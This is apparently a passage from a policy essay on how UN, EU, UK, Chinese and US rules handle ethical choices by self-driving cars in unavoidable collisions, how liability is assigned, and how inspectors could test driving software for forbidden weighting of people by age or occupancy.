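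The careful-driver benchmark is useful for speed and following distance, where people have a fair idea of what careful drivers do. It doesn't help much when harm is unavoidable. A careful driver with half a second to react has no considered policy on whether to hit one person or three, so there is no human standard for the car to match.

The draft GTR did address crashes that a car can't prevent. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Sidley, quotes the January draft: "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity." That sentence includes no ban on weighting people by age and no protection for people outside the car. A maker could take "severity" to mean the total number of injuries, the worst single injury, or the force of the impact. In the case of one person against three, these readings could favour different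 paths, as could different readings of the EU's duty to minimise risks.

The difference between the EU and UN wording could affect trade. The EU will probably bring Regulation 185 into its own approval system soon, according to Inside Global Tech. If the EU then accepted UN approvals in place of its own, imported cars would not have to meet its ban on putting occupants first unless the EU kept the ban as an extra requirement or the UN adopted an equivalent. The UN group could add one when it amends the regulation. It plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

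### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details to a statement of safety principles that the government must publish. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, is a consultation on this statement.

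The choice of benchmark had been contested. In a joint report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three options: safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. The first is the easiest to meet because the average includes drunk drivers. If drunk drivers made 1% of journeys and caused 20% of all deaths, a car that was only as safe as the average driver would be about 24% more dangerous than a sober driver.

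The same report rightly discusses equity in the distribution of risk separately from the level of safety. Both aims of the 2024 act concern how safe driving is in general, not who bears the remaining risk. A principle about how risk may be shared would fill that gap without requiring Parliament to solve any trolley problems.

China issued ethics guidance on automated driving in 2025 and safety rules in August 2026. That January, its representative had told the UN working party that the national regulation was based on the draft GTR but added more detailed provisions. More detail could make the rules easier to enforce, since an inspector can check a distance in metres more easily than judge whether conduct is "appropriate".

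As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state law addressed moral dilemmas. Arizona's law, for example, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its driving system fails, but it doesn't specify whom the car should protect. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA's request for comments on the draft regulation, invited views on technical merit, compatibility with American standards, innovation and data, but did not list ethics as a topic.

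The European clauses would also be awkward to copy into American law. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance instead of seeking approval first. A minimum passing distance could be specific and objective enough, but a ban on "subordinating" pedestrians could not unless somebody turned it into a test. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text, though it may influence American regulators. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, is intended to replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

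### Who pays under statute

Compensation statutes mostly do not require anyone to establish which human was at fault. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner or operating company, is liable for injuries it causes on the road even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

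Britain will also make a company responsible for how the car drives. A UK government policy paper describes the "authorised self-driving entity", a legal role proposed by the two law commissions. This entity puts a vehicle forward for authorisation, and may be the carmaker, a software designer or a joint venture between them. The authorities first check its reputation and finances. This partly solves the problem of dividing responsibility among several companies, which Nyholm's account left open, because one of them has to take on the role in advance.

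In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective. But if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury, a court has to presume a defect unless the maker rebuts it. A pedestrian might therefore use the EU's occupant clause to claim compensation, as well as to complain to the authority, but she would still have to show that the car's software put its occupants first.

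### Detecting a breach

Much driving software is opaque, which makes it difficult to inspect. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) analyses how the EU regulation deals with this. It starts from Jenna Burrell's three reasons why algorithms are hard to understand: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning produces systems that even experts struggle to interpret. Eriksson adds that some of a car's behaviour emerges only from its interactions with an open physical environment. An inspector could understand every line of the code and still not foresee what happens when two cautious cars and an impatient cyclist meet at a junction.

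Eriksson finds that the regulation responds in three ways. It limits where and when the cars may drive, tests how the whole vehicle behaves in chosen scenarios instead of examining how each component works, and moves part of the assessment onto public roads through road tests and monitoring after sale. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public have become subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding.

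Eriksson's description fits driverless cars better than ordinary ones, because driverless cars' software can change after approval and pedestrians cannot opt out. Any new car could also be called an experiment to some extent, as recalls of ordinary cars show, and no amount of laboratory work would produce certainty. Eriksson's description also exposes a weakness in the ethical clauses. Monitoring works for problems that recur, such as cars stopping in front of ambulances, but unavoidable choices between people are so rare that a forbidden preference could stay in a fleet for years without showing up in the crash record.

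An inspector must therefore look for the preference before it harms anyone, and European law provides some of the access needed. The manufacturer's analysis must cover how the ADS makes decisions, including in emergency manoeuvres. Confidential material stays with the manufacturer, who must make it available for inspection and keep it for ten years after production of the model ends. The authority makes spot checks, chooses functions to test on a track, and may add scenarios beyond the standard list. Ciuffo and colleagues' testing guidance does not explain how to check any of the ethical clauses.

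For a written planner, the inspector can begin by checking whether it receives the information that a forbidden rule would need. If the sensing software never estimates age and passes the planner only a position, a speed and the label "pedestrian", the planner cannot favour children as such. It may still treat them differently because they are smaller or move differently. If the planner receives the number of people on board, the inspector should find out how it uses that number. There can be a good reason to use it, since an empty car can drive into a wall without killing anyone inside.

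This search does not work for a learned policy, which may respond to signs of age in the camera images without any label. The inspector has to test the policy in pairs of simulated scenes. In the first scene, the child is on the left and the adult on the right. The second is identical except that they swap places. Suppose the car hits the person on the left in 50% of runs of the first scene and 55% of runs of the second. An inspector would need about 1,600 runs of each scene for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is practical in simulation but not on a test track.

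Even a clear difference in the car's behavior would not prove that it was weighing ages. The child is smaller, so the sensors may have detected her later, or the car may have had more room to pass her. The inspector could replace her with a short adult, or change only the apparent age in the images. If the difference persisted when size and movement were the same, forbidden weighting by age would be the most likely explanation.

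The inspector can test the occupant rule by finding how high the risk to a pedestrian must be before the car swerves. Suppose swerving would give the occupant a 20% chance of dying, and staying on course would endanger only the pedestrian. The inspector raises the pedestrian's risk of dying in small steps. An impartial car would begin to swerve once that risk passed 20%. If this car waits until 30%, it gives the occupant's life one and a half times as much weight as the pedestrian's, because 1.5 × 20% = 30%.

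The maker could answer that its own model put the pedestrian's risk at 20%, while the inspector's model put it at 30%, so the car treated both people equally according to the information it had. The alleged breach would then be an error in predicting injuries, although the pedestrian would be no safer. To prevent this defence, the authority needs its own model of how badly collisions hurt people, or must at least check the maker's model against crash data. Otherwise a maker could favour its customers by underestimating the harm to everybody else.

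After a real crash, the inspector depends on what the car recorded. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2021) illustrates this with the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The ITU asks what data the public would expect the vehicle to have recorded.

An autonomous vehicle in the EU must record that a collision occurred, when its emergency operation began, where it was and which software version was running. Annex II does not require it to record the paths it rejected or the risks it assigned to them. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. An investigator could establish from these entries that the car tried to avoid Molly, but not whether it rejected a safer path for her in order to protect somebody else. If the law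 required the planner to save its best few alternatives and their estimated risks for the last seconds before a crash, investigators could check directly whether the car had followed the ethical clauses. For end-to-end systems, which may not calculate such alternatives, they could replay the recorded sensor data in a simulator and vary the people in the scene.

Outsiders currently have little chance of doing this work. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from the European Transport Safety Council, criticises European authorities for withholding reports of system failures and near-collisions from researchers and the public. The piece concerns cars that still need an attentive driver. The same secrecy would be worse for driverless cars, because the people Eriksson describes as subjects of the experiment could not see its results.

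Any software update can invalidate earlier test results. The EU regulation requires makers to identify the software version in each car, so an inspector can tell whether a test still applies to the cars on the road. For learned systems, even a small retraining could change whom the car endangers, and the paired tests would have to be repeated. The UN group that will amend the 2026 rules has end-to-end systems on its agenda, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the group as meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December.
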